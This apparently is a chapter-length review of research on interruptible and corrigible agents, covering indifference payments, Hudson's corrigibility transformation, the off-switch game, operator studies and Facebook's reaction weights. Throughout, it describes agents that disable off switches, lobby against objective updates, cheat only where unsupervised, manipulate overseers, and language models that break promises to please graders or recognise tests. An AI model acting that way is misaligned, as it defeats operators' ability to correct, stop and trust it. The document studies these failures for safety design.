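*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, examines this question for interruptions. In its example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, the operator shuts down the robot and carries it in, so the robot receives nothing. If we treat each outing as a single decision, the average reward for going outside falls from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The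 operator only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to neglect carrying boxes in, which is the more important job.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not stop it from eventually learning what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether an agent has this property can depend on a small detail of its learning rule. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, adjust the value of an action towards different targets:

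$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the agent takes it, whereas Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, even if an operator forced it on the agent.

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.5 and can earn 1 a step in an area where an operator may stop it, or 0.9 a step elsewhere. Without interruptions, entering the area is worth 2 and staying away is worth 1.8. If the operator stops the agent half the time, and the agent loses one step's reward at each stop, the next state is worth 2 when the agent acts freely and at most 1 when it is stopped. Q-learning's target is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the agent keeps entering the area. Sarsa's target averages at most 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, below the 1.8 for staying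 away, so the agent learns to stay away.

Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They also constructed a safely interruptible version of a theoretical agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic computable environment. High capability alone therefore does not make an agent resist interruption.

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this is not what makes Q-learning safe, although some researchers had thought it was. They compared four learning rules in three tests. In the first, an agent can disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the second, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

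The third test has a flawed reward that gives the agent more for cheating than for doing the task. The agent chooses between a simulation, where the reward is 1 for cheating and 0 for honest work, and reality, where it is 3 for cheating and 2 for honest work. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

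| Learning rule | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, tries to cheat in both places and gets caught |
| Repaired Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, where nobody checks, and cheats |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves honestly in the simulation and cheats in reality |

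Repaired Sarsa ignores interruptions as Q-learning does, even though it is not off-policy. Whether a method ignores them depends on whether its learning rule includes the effects of interference when evaluating a policy. Evolution strategies include all of these effects, because they try variations of a policy and keep whatever earns the most total reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safe.

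Langlois and Everitt's third test suggests that an agent that learned by trying out whole policies could respond correctly throughout a pre-deployment sweep of its settings, because good test results get it deployed, and then behave differently in use. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's open cheating is preferable, even though it earns less reward, because it shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed. Their environments have only a few situations, and their proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every situation and action, so the results may not carry over exactly to large neural networks.

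An agent that ignores interference also fails to plan for its effects. Agents that follow either of the two rules that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they don't account for the random moves that follow. A software agent that plans as though its settings will never change will not bring a database into a safe state before a change that the operator has announced. Orseau and Armstrong name scheduled interruptions as an open problem because the agent should prepare for them without resisting them.

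### From interruptions to settings

Q-learning tolerates interruptions, but it may not tolerate changes to its objective weights. An interruption replaces the agent's action, whereas a new weight arrives through the agent's input, and Q-learning treats changes in input as part of the environment it must learn to act in. Langlois and Everitt make a similar point about the whisky. If the learning program recorded the moves the drunk agent chose rather than the random moves it actually made, Q-learning would treat the randomness as part of the environment and learn to avoid the whisky.

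For a conditioned policy, the outcome depends on which weights the learning program uses to value the next situation. If the weights change from w to w′ during a step, there are two obvious targets:

$$y_{\text{hedonistic}} = w \cdot r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';w') \qquad\quad y_{\text{ignorant}} = w \cdot r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';w)$$

The formulas differ by a single prime mark, which a programmer could easily get wrong without noticing. Abels and colleagues trained their mining cart with the ignorant form, which values the reward and the next situation at the same weights. A third target, which uses the actions the agent will take at w′ but scores them at w, would produce a realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues (2021) suggest that some versions of Sarsa may naturally produce realistic agents and that Q-learning may naturally produce ignorant ones.

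If the settings stay fixed throughout each training episode, w and w′ are always the same, so all these targets agree. Fumarola and Ruan trained their agent this way, so it never practised influencing its settings or earned reward for doing so. We can infer that such an agent is unlikely to manoeuvre against a change during deployment, but this is not an experimental result. An agent that learns about its operator in some other way, such as by reading, might still work out how to interfere.

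Designers who add mid-task changes to training so that the policy learns to handle them must decide what triggers the changes. If the changes come at random times, a hedonistic target can teach the robot to hurry through its most profitable trips before the cost weight rises, but it can't teach the robot to prevent the rise.

If the robot's own behaviour triggers the changes, training can teach it to interfere with them. Suppose an alarm raises the cost weight whenever a sensor detects the robot near people. With a hedonistic target, episodes without an alarm score higher, so training reinforces whatever behaviour prevented the alarm. The robot may learn to keep its distance from people, which is what the designers want, or to stay out of the sensor's view. The ignorant target doesn't create this incentive, because it calculates the value of what follows an alarm using the old weight.

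### Telling the agents apart

The table of weight changes suggests a test in which the robot can take either of two equally good corridors, one with a sensor that triggers a weight change, and is allowed to learn what the sensor does.

- If the sensor raises the cost weight from 0.5 to 1, the hedonistic and realistic agents should both avoid that corridor.
- If it raises the weight only to 0.6, just the hedonistic agent should avoid it.
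- If it cuts the weight to 0, the hedonistic agent should seek it out.

An ignorant agent should show no preference in any of the three cases.

An agent may also show no preference because it does not understand what the sensor does. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of a standard grid-world test for resistance to interruption, without telling them the goal or the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored near the maximum on the hidden safety measure, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked onto the square and, after the shutdown, concluded that it must have picked the item up. Testers should check that an agent understands how a change comes about before they count its indifference as a good sign.

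### Current language models

Training can teach a language model to aim for the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two versions of each copy by training it further on thousands of invented documents. One version's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other version's documents swapped these preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its programming task.

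| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators. They also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b with rewards for cheating on software tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

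The o3 results come from a single training run on mostly short programming exercises, so they may not predict how a released model behaves on long jobs. But they do show that a model can know what its developers want and still act on what it believes the grader will reward. An operator who writes "honesty before completion" into a system prompt could face the same problem, although Højmark and colleagues did not test changes to written priorities.

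A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake resembles the hedonistic agent. It would follow new priorities as long as it believed the grader rewarded them, and it might try to influence the grader. Another model might seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and would be closer to the realistic agent. It would have no reason to keep cooperating once the grader could no longer affect what the model cares about. The measurements by Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between these two kinds of model. Researchers have found that some models act to avoid modification, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with hidden agendas in controlled tests of frontier models.

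Models can also recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a capable model that reads the grader's preference in its prompt may suspect a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. Similarly, if an operator announces a change of priorities in the prompt and the model complies, it may be doing so only because it thinks someone is checking.

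## Designs that remove the incentive to interfere

A delivery robot scores each future trip by the weights in force at the time of that trip. It expects 800 points from its last 100 trips, but only 700 if the operator raises its cost weight from 0.5 to 1, so it has an incentive to prevent the change. Designers can remove that incentive by giving the robot the 100-point difference when the operator changes the weight.

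### Indifference payments

An indifference payment is extra reward that an agent receives at the moment of a change. It equals what the agent could still have earned under the old weights minus what it will earn under the new ones:

$$C = V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}} = 800 - 700 = 100$$

The robot now expects 800 points either way. If the operator instead cuts the cost weight to zero, the robot's expected score rises to 1,000, so the payment is −200 and the robot gains nothing by trying to cause the cut. Once the robot has received the payment, it can't change the amount, so it does its best under the new weights.

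The compensating reward must be calculated the same way the agent scores its future. An agent that judges everything by its present weights loses only 50 points when the weight rises to 1. A compensating reward of 100 would leave it 50 points better off, giving it a reason to trigger the change.

The idea began with Armstrong (2010), who imagined in *Utility indifference* a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would gain nothing by taking control of them.

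### The wristband robot

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) includes a numerical example. A robot at the door of a concert hall gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink. Half of the guests are old enough, and their appearance correctly indicates whether they are two times in three. The robot loses 1 point if it asks for ID. Staff check 1% of guests at random, and the robot loses 1 point if they have to correct its decision. Later the same robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving a guest without one.

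The robot causes no trouble when it does either job alone, but when it maximises the sum of both scores, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks.

| Who gets a wristband | Door | Bar | Total | Total with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests who look old enough | −0.003 | 0.500 | 0.497 | −0.003 |
| Everyone | −0.005 | 0.995 | 0.990 | −0.005 |

The robot's score is adjusted when it moves from the door to the bar. A guest with a wristband is then worth 1 point at the bar and nothing more at the door, so the robot loses 1 point for each such guest. This cancels what it would have gained from handing out extra wristbands, so it goes back to judging guests by their looks. It still serves drinks properly afterwards, because the points have already been deducted.

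Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual instead ties the reward to something the robot cannot influence. The bar score now counts only guests whose ID the staff checked. Serving one of them a drink earns 1 point if the guest was old enough and loses 1 if not. The robot can't affect whom the staff check or how old anyone is, so an undeserved wristband earns it nothing. It usually can't tell whether the staff have checked a guest, so it has to treat every guest as one who may count. It therefore gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

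Designers could set the delivery robot's cost weight using a count of people at the building's entrance instead of a sensor that the robot can avoid. This works only if the entrance count reliably indicates how crowded the loading bay is.

Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that the payment rule is not stable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value under the new reward. If the delivery robot's designers subtracted 99% of that value, the payment would be 107 and the robot would expect 807 points after the change. The robot would then have a reason to keep the rule, but it would also have an incentive of 7 points to bring about the change if it could.

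### An input terminal for new objectives

The wristband robot changes its objective once, at a known time. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, designed an agent whose operators can change its objective repeatedly. The agent has a permanent outer reward function, which refers to an inner one that authorised people can replace through a terminal. If i is the current inner function and p is the one from the step before, the agent's reward for moving from situation x to x′ is

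$$R = i(x,x') + V_p - V_i$$

The last two terms cancel unless someone has just uploaded a new function. When someone has, they are the indifference payment.

Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public turns against petrol cars and uploads a new objective function that deducts 2 points for each one. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby to delay the upload. Without a compensating reward for the change, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and with enough influence it delayed the upload for the whole run. It never lobbied when it received the compensating reward.

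Holtman proves that, until an upload, the agent acts exactly as it would if its current function were permanent, provided the terminal correctly reports the current and previous functions. Holtman also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls future uploads, provided a change in the signal affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. The lamp that showed the delivery robot's cost weight would break this second condition too. The proofs hold the discount factor constant, so they cover only changes to reward weights.

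An agent that plans as if nothing will change makes some odd decisions. In one simulation, it stopped production just before the upload to build petrol-car machinery that it never used. In another, it skipped maintenance on the electric-car equipment, which broke down when the factory needed it. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares it to civil servants who process grants under a failing policy until the day it ends. The blindness is also useful, because a project team that assumes its goals are fixed doesn't lobby its managers. To prevent the neglected maintenance, Holtman proposes penalizing the agent when it lets equipment for a later objective decay. Designers then have to know what the later objective might be, which is easier with reward weights than with arbitrary uploads because the admissible range defines the possible weights. The delivery robot could lose points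 for letting its brakes wear below the condition that a cost weight of 2 would require.

A second factory simulation exposed a more serious fault. If the agent ignores the upload, the public wrecks its petrol-car equipment three steps later. The payment depends on an imagined future in which the agent ignores the upload, so the attack makes that future worth less. At intermediate levels of influence, the agent lobbied to delay the upload. The delivery robot would have a similar incentive if its operator locked up any robot that made three more trips at the old weight. The imagined future would then be worth 24 points instead of 800, and each trip by which the robot delayed the change would earn it another 8. At higher levels of influence, the factory agent stopped lobbying before the upload, apparently because in the imagined future it could lobby afterward instead.

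A frozen policy receives no reward while it runs, so payments can influence it only through training. Designers can add the payment to the hedonistic learning target:

$$w \cdot r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';w') + \gamma\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a';w) - \max_{a'} Q(s',a';w')\Big] = w \cdot r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';w)$$

The right-hand side is the ignorant target, which Abels and colleagues used for their mining cart. It has the same effect as an exact compensating reward, but designers don't have to calculate one.

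### Keeping the control working and the operator informed

Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets three aims for such designs: the agent should want to preserve the switch, and should want neither to prevent its use nor to cause it. A payment achieves the last two. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) also asked for more than indifference. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system should repair a broken safety measure or at least report it, and should not deceive its programmers. A payment gives the delivery robot no reason to do any of this, so the robot will not stop to clean mud off the camera that shows the operator its near misses.

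Even a small side benefit can make an indifferent agent destroy the control. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes an earlier version of the car factory in which the agent could disable its stop button. The agent left the button alone when disabling it cut that step's output by 1%, but either disabled or pressed the button when disabling it raised output by 1%.

Designers can make interference counterproductive. Holtman suggests that the agent keep its current objective only while it keeps receiving signed permission messages from an operations centre, and that it treat a break in the messages as a press of the button. The delivery robot's faster settings could likewise lapse unless the operator's office renewed them every minute. A robot that tore off its antenna would then slow down instead of escaping control.

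The problem of the uninformed operator is harder. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set three criteria for an agent that people can safely shut down:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the person asks.
- Vigilance: the person asks whenever letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it.
- Caution: stopping the agent does not leave the person worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

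"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that an agent does people no harm on average if it meets three conditions. The agent shuts down when told to (obedience), the person tells it to shut down whenever letting it continue would do harm on average (vigilance), and shutting it down does no harm on average (caution). Vigilance depends partly on the agent, since it can hide what the person needs to know. Caution rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable, and also a delivery robot that parks across a fire exit every time it stops.

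Carey and Everitt also built a case in which indifference fails. A person would prefer shutdown half the time. The agent can manipulate the person, which earns it a little extra reward and sometimes stops the person from requesting shutdown when they should. The compensating reward removes an indifferent agent's incentive to influence the request, but the agent still manipulates the person to get the extra reward, then obeys every request it receives. The person's average result is −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down would have given 0.

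A variant called causal indifference scores the agent in two hypothetical worlds, one where someone has set the instruction to "continue" and one where someone has set it to "stop". The agent prepares for both and ignores its own influence on which one occurs. This gives it a reason to keep its brakes working, but in Carey and Everitt's example it still manipulates the person. They propose an algorithm that imposes the three criteria directly, but concede that it needs to know the person's true preferences, and designers who knew those would have little need for a control.

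### Scoring the agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, last revised in August 2026, proposes a design that doesn't rely on compensating the agent for changes to its goal. It defines a goal as a reward function and a discount factor, so changing either counts as an update. Designers convert an ordinary goal into a corrigible one in three steps.

1. They let the agent refuse any update at no cost. An agent that wants to avoid an update no longer has to take a detour or break a sensor, because refusing is cheaper.
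2. They reward the agent as soon as it chooses an action, and train it to look no further ahead than that reward. The reward is the long-run total that the agent would expect, under its original goal, if it took the action and refused all updates. It receives this amount even if it accepts them.
3. They add a small bonus, δ, for choosing to accept.

If Q is the expected total under the original goal, the reward for action a in situation s is

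$$R_C(s,a) = Q(s,\,a \text{ and refuse}) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if the agent accepts updates} \\ 0 & \text{if it refuses} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the delivery robot scores future outcomes using its present weights and can avoid the crowd sensor by taking a detour that loses it 30 points over 100 trips. We treat the 100 trips as one choice and set the bonus to 1.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
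|---|---|---|
| Usual route, refuse updates | 800 | 800 |
| Usual route, accept updates | 750 | 801 |
| Detour, refuse updates | 770 | 770 |
| Detour, accept updates | 770 | 771 |

If the robot could not refuse an update, it would take the detour, since 770 is more than 750. If it could refuse, it would keep to its usual route and do so. Under the transformed goal, it keeps to its usual route and accepts the update. The bonus rewards willingness to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so the robot has no reason to provoke one.

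Hudson proves that this design works for any original goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself, and that the agent loses no performance before the first update request. The performance result assumes that an action's effects do not depend on the goal behind it. The design also does not discourage interference that has no downside for the agent, so disrupting the channel must have at least a small downside.

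In a small grid world, agents had to cross a tile that usually sent a legitimate shutdown signal. Agents with the transformed goal accepted nearly every signal, while standard agents refused most of them. Agents that could not refuse often learned to press a button that disabled the signal. In a second grid world, picking certain fruit triggered a change of goal, and agents that could not refuse the change learned to avoid that fruit. Forcing agents to accept can therefore lead them to resist in ways the operator is less likely to see.

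Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks and the option of switching off a monitor that could shut them down. Stating the transformed goal in the prompt cut the rate at which they switched it off from 73% to 1%. But the statement explicitly told the models not to switch off the monitor, so the result shows that they follow a stated goal, not whether training would give them one. The models also still cheated at the tasks about nine times in ten, because the transformation preserves the original goal and its faults until someone corrects it.

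Giving an agent a working way to refuse helps with monitoring, though some operators will dislike it. A correctly trained agent never has a reason to refuse, so the operator can treat any refusal in the log as an alarm.

### Errors in the value estimates

An agent is exactly indifferent to a change in its objective only if the designers set the values exactly right. In a simulation in Holtman's earlier paper, designers tried to remove the agent's incentive to lobby by fixing in advance how many points an electric car would earn after the change. At 2 points per car, the agent left the public's decision alone. At 1.5 points it lobbied for a later change, and at 2.5 points for an earlier one.

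Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found the same brittleness in an agent that receives a reward when it is shut down. The agent went to the place where people could shut it down if avoiding that place reduced its total reward by a trivial amount, but if avoiding it added a trivial amount, the agent stayed away and nobody could stop it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke advise designers to calculate the compensatory reward from the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong, because indifference depends on what the agent expects. This advice suits an agent that plans from a model, but it helps less with one that learns from the total reward it receives, since that agent will learn about any regular excess.

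Hudson's design is less exposed to such errors. For a given action, the agent uses the same estimate whether it accepts or refuses, so accepting scores δ higher however wrong the estimate is. Errors can still lead the agent to choose the wrong action. For example, the delivery robot would take the detour if it overrated that route by more than 30 points.

### Helpers, successors and trained networks

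An agent may delegate part of its work to another agent. If a scheduling agent creates a helper with a copy of its current priorities, the operator's next update reaches only the scheduler. Compensatory rewards do not discourage this. Holtman's factory agent was indifferent between building a second assembly line with a stoppable controller and building one with an unstoppable controller. A penalty for outcomes that scored poorly under the new objective made it choose the stoppable line. However, the penalty would not cover a line that made only petrol engines, because the reward function counted finished cars.

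Hudson extends the transformation with a penalty for creating any agent that is not corrigible, but assumes designers can list the actions that create such an agent. A firm can avoid part of the problem by having every helper read its weights from a single store that the operator controls, instead of receiving a copy.

A trained network may also not have the goal that its designers used to score it. Holtman's proofs describe an agent that plans explicitly by a written reward function, but a network may have learned only behaviour that scored well. Hudson replies that training never favours refusing an update or giving up reward to avoid one, so corrigible behaviour is likely even in a network that does not pursue any clear goal. This is plausible in situations that resemble training.

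The late copy of o3 described earlier, whose honesty depended on what it believed its grader wanted, is a reason to doubt other approaches. Hudson also has a partial answer to this problem. Because the reward arrives before the action takes effect, even an agent that values reward for its own sake gains nothing by tampering with it. This holds only if the network has learned to look no further than its next reward. Hudson regards this short-sightedness as a natural default, but developers often train agents on long tasks that reward looking further ahead.

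### Agents that are unsure what people want

Another approach tries to give the agent a positive reason to accept correction. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a machine tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. The machine can therefore learn about the person's wishes from a request to shut down.

Suppose the delivery robot thinks a trip through the loading bay is equally likely to be worth 6 or −10 points to the operator. Setting off without asking is worth −2 on average, and staying put is worth 0. If the robot leaves its off switch working and the operator stops only the bad trips, the average is 3. The robot therefore has a reason to protect the switch and keep the operator informed, a reason that a payment would not give it.

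The robot has no reason to keep the off switch once it is certain of the trip's value. If it is sure that the trip is worth 6, and the operator wrongly stops one good trip in ten, a working switch lowers the average value to 5.4, so the robot has an incentive to disable the switch.

Carey argues that such certainty can come from a simple mistake. In his example, a programming error gives the machine the wrong sign on part of its reward function one time in ten. In half of those cases, it does something that loses the person 50 points, whatever the person says, and no strategy then gives the person a positive average result. Adding a shutdown instruction that the machine may ignore does not help, but one that it must obey raises the person's average to 0.9. That benefit disappears if the machine can take a path that avoids the shutdown button. Carey accepts the original theorem where the machine's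 model of people is correct. He objects that people need an off switch most when the model is wrong, so the machine's safety should depend on one small component that engineers can check.

The same weakness affects adjustable weights. Suppose the robot has inferred from past corrections that the right cost weight is 0.6, and it treats the operator's new setting of 1 as evidence that counts for a tenth of its new estimate. The estimate rises to 0.64, below the threshold of 2/3, so the robot keeps using the loading bay. An operator who needs the setting to work as a command should not let the agent average it with its own estimate. The agent can still use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the operator.

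### Frequent, small changes

Most of this work concerns a single shutdown or goal replacement. Carey and Everitt concentrate on shutdown partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. By contrast, a robot with a new cost weight keeps driving, and its operator may change the weight again ten minutes later.

Exact payments can handle this. If the operator raises the weight from 0.5 to 1, the robot receives 100 points, then earns 70 over the next ten trips. The remaining 90 trips are worth 630 points at a weight of 1 and 720 at 0.5, so if the operator then restores the old weight, the payment is −90. The total is 100 + 70 − 90 + 720, which is 800 again.

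Errors in the compensating reward add up when updates are repeated. An excess of 2 points hardly matters at a shutdown, which happens once. But a robot that passes in and out of a sensor's range 50 times a day could collect 100 extra points from the same error, and training would reinforce the crossings. Hudson's bonus avoids this because the robot receives it whether or not an update occurs.

Small changes to an agent's objective weights usually give it little reason to resist. If the operator raises the delivery robot's cost weight only to 0.6, for example, the robot keeps its route. But if the robot expects the operator to keep raising the weight to 1, and can stop the process only at the first step, it has as much reason to resist that step as to resist the whole change.

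Bureaucratic blindness also hurts performance more when settings change often. A robot that treats every weight as permanent will set off for the loading bay at 8.55 even if the bay's cost weight rises at 9.00 every morning. Designers can let the robot anticipate scheduled changes, since it cannot influence the clock. At worst it will hurry to finish its trips through the bay before nine, which testers can look for. Changes that depend on sensors or on the operator's judgement still need a design that removes the incentive to interfere.

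## Who sets the weights, and how they can be misled

The designs described so far make the delivery robot accept any cost weight, good or bad, that arrives through the operator's channel. Its safety therefore depends on who chooses the weights and what they know.

### Choosing good values

Even specialists find it hard to choose weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of a simulated moon lander to match an expert's preferences. They watched 15 pairs of landing clips and knew which clip in each pair the expert preferred. Five practitioners saw only the total reward that their weights gave each clip. The other six also saw an alignment score, which, when there are no ties, is

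$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

P is the number of pairs that the weights and the expert rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank differently. If they agree on 12 of 15 pairs, the score is 0.6.

The researchers then trained landers on each person's final weights. The landers touched down on the pad in 63% of runs if the practitioner had seen the alignment score, and in 20% if not. The standard error on the second figure is large enough to be consistent with one near-perfect set of weights and four complete failures. The score mostly summarised what the five practitioners without it could have counted for themselves, so the way an interface presents information matters a great deal. Practitioners made 44 adjustments on average with the score and 50 without it, which is too many for an operator whose robot is already in a crowded corridor.

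In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people used sliders to tune reward weights for several small grid worlds. They worked faster and got better results when they tuned each world separately than when they looked for one setting to suit them all. This favours adjustable weights, since an operator can choose one value for a crowded corridor and another for an empty one.

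The difficulty remains when a conversation replaces the sliders. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes software that turns a planner's spoken wishes about pickups and deliveries into weights. In one session the user kept asking for a shorter delivery delay. A weight of 0.8 on the delay gave a delay of 288 minutes. Raising the weight to 0.9 cut the delay to 285 minutes but made the pickup duration longer. Giving the delay absolute priority left it at 285 minutes. Someone who sees only the weights can't tell whether 285 minutes is the shortest possible delay or the software has misinterpreted the request.

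It would be more useful to show the operator which outcomes are available. In *Interactive Reward Tuning*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues built a display that groups similar behaviours, so that a user can watch clips from a whole cluster before choosing weights. Simulated users reached an average utility of at least 0.95 after 15 queries, but real people may be less consistent.

### Feeling in control

In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (2024), Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues tested live settings with 23 people. A robot arm traced a heart and a house with a paintbrush while the participants moved two sliders that set the brush's height and angle. They also tried a joystick with automatic assistance, and a version in which they picked one of six preset styles before the robot started. The share who felt they had control was 82% with the sliders,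 73% with the joystick and 30% with the presets. Both kinds of live control took more mental effort than the presets, and some people disliked looking back and forth between the screen and the robot.

The bristles dragged, which shifted the robot's lines away from the outline. Nobody could correct this in the preset version, but people with live control covered more of the outline, probably because they compensated for the drag. A person with live control can therefore make up for a fault that wasn't anticipated in training, at least when they can easily see it.

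The results are less promising when people choose settings to get a high score. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 116 people play the cooking game Overcooked with an AI partner and paid them a bonus for each dish. Participants could encourage or discourage the partner from delivering dishes and from putting onions in the pot, or leave either setting neutral. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think participants wanted a partner whose next move they could predict.

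Participants also rated the partner as more effective when they chose its settings than when the experimenters fixed and displayed them. The difference was about 0.9 points on a 21-point scale, after adjusting for differences in score. An operator's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right. Training on varied weights did not itself make the partner worse. In an earlier experiment with 59 people, a partner trained this way and then set to neutral did better than a standard partner in four of the five kitchens.

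### Operators under time pressure

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use software agents configured them in advance to prevent particular mistakes, revised plans with them and reviewed the results, but did little to monitor them in real time. If operators of adjustable agents work the same way, they will make most changes to the weights without time pressure and the rest in a hurry after an alarm.

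Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how time pressure affects experts who receive AI advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Half of the images had a time limit. The advice improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure made the errors larger and moved the experts' estimates closer to the AI system's, but it did not make these reversals more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the advice less, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

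The timing of advice also matters. In an experiment with 17 people under mental load, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) found that changing when the AI gave feedback shifted their failures from quick, blind compliance to delayed, conflicted decisions.

Neither experiment asked people to change an agent's weights. Still, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An alarm screen should therefore not open with a recommended cost weight filled in. The operator could instead pick from a few tested settings and then see the robot's recommendation. This takes a few seconds longer, so the robot may need to switch itself to a cautious setting while the operator decides.

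### Facebook's reaction weights

Social platforms are the largest case in which people adjust objective weights on a running system. A ranking program is not an agent in the full sense. It sorts posts each time someone opens the feed, and it need not plan ahead. But its scoring resembles the delivery robot's. In simplified form, it predicts the probability $p_i$ that a user will respond to a post in each way i, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

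$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions beside the "like": love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, used internal documents to trace how much each reaction counted, with a like worth 1:

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
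| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose 10% of viewers would like post A and 1% would click "angry", while 4% would like post B and 3% would click "angry". If a like has a weight of 1 and "angry" has a weight of 5, B ranks higher, with a score of 0.19 to A's 0.15. The 2018 cut from 5 to 4 would have left B ahead, by 0.16 to 0.14. A overtakes B only when the "angry" weight falls below 3.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline singled out anger, although Facebook had raised all five reactions equally. Anger was also the rarest, with 429 million clicks a week in 2020, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. It still mattered because angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news, as Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019.

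A Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. A proposal to cut the weights began to circulate in July 2019, but at the last minute the company dropped its plan to apply the cut worldwide. When Facebook finally set the weight on "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Facebook adjusted other signals in the same round, so the change to the angry weight may not explain all of the improvement.

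### How publishers adapted

In January 2018 Facebook also began to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the internal points system the company used to judge the change. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. People spent less time on the site, as Facebook had predicted, and the fall in comments slowed.

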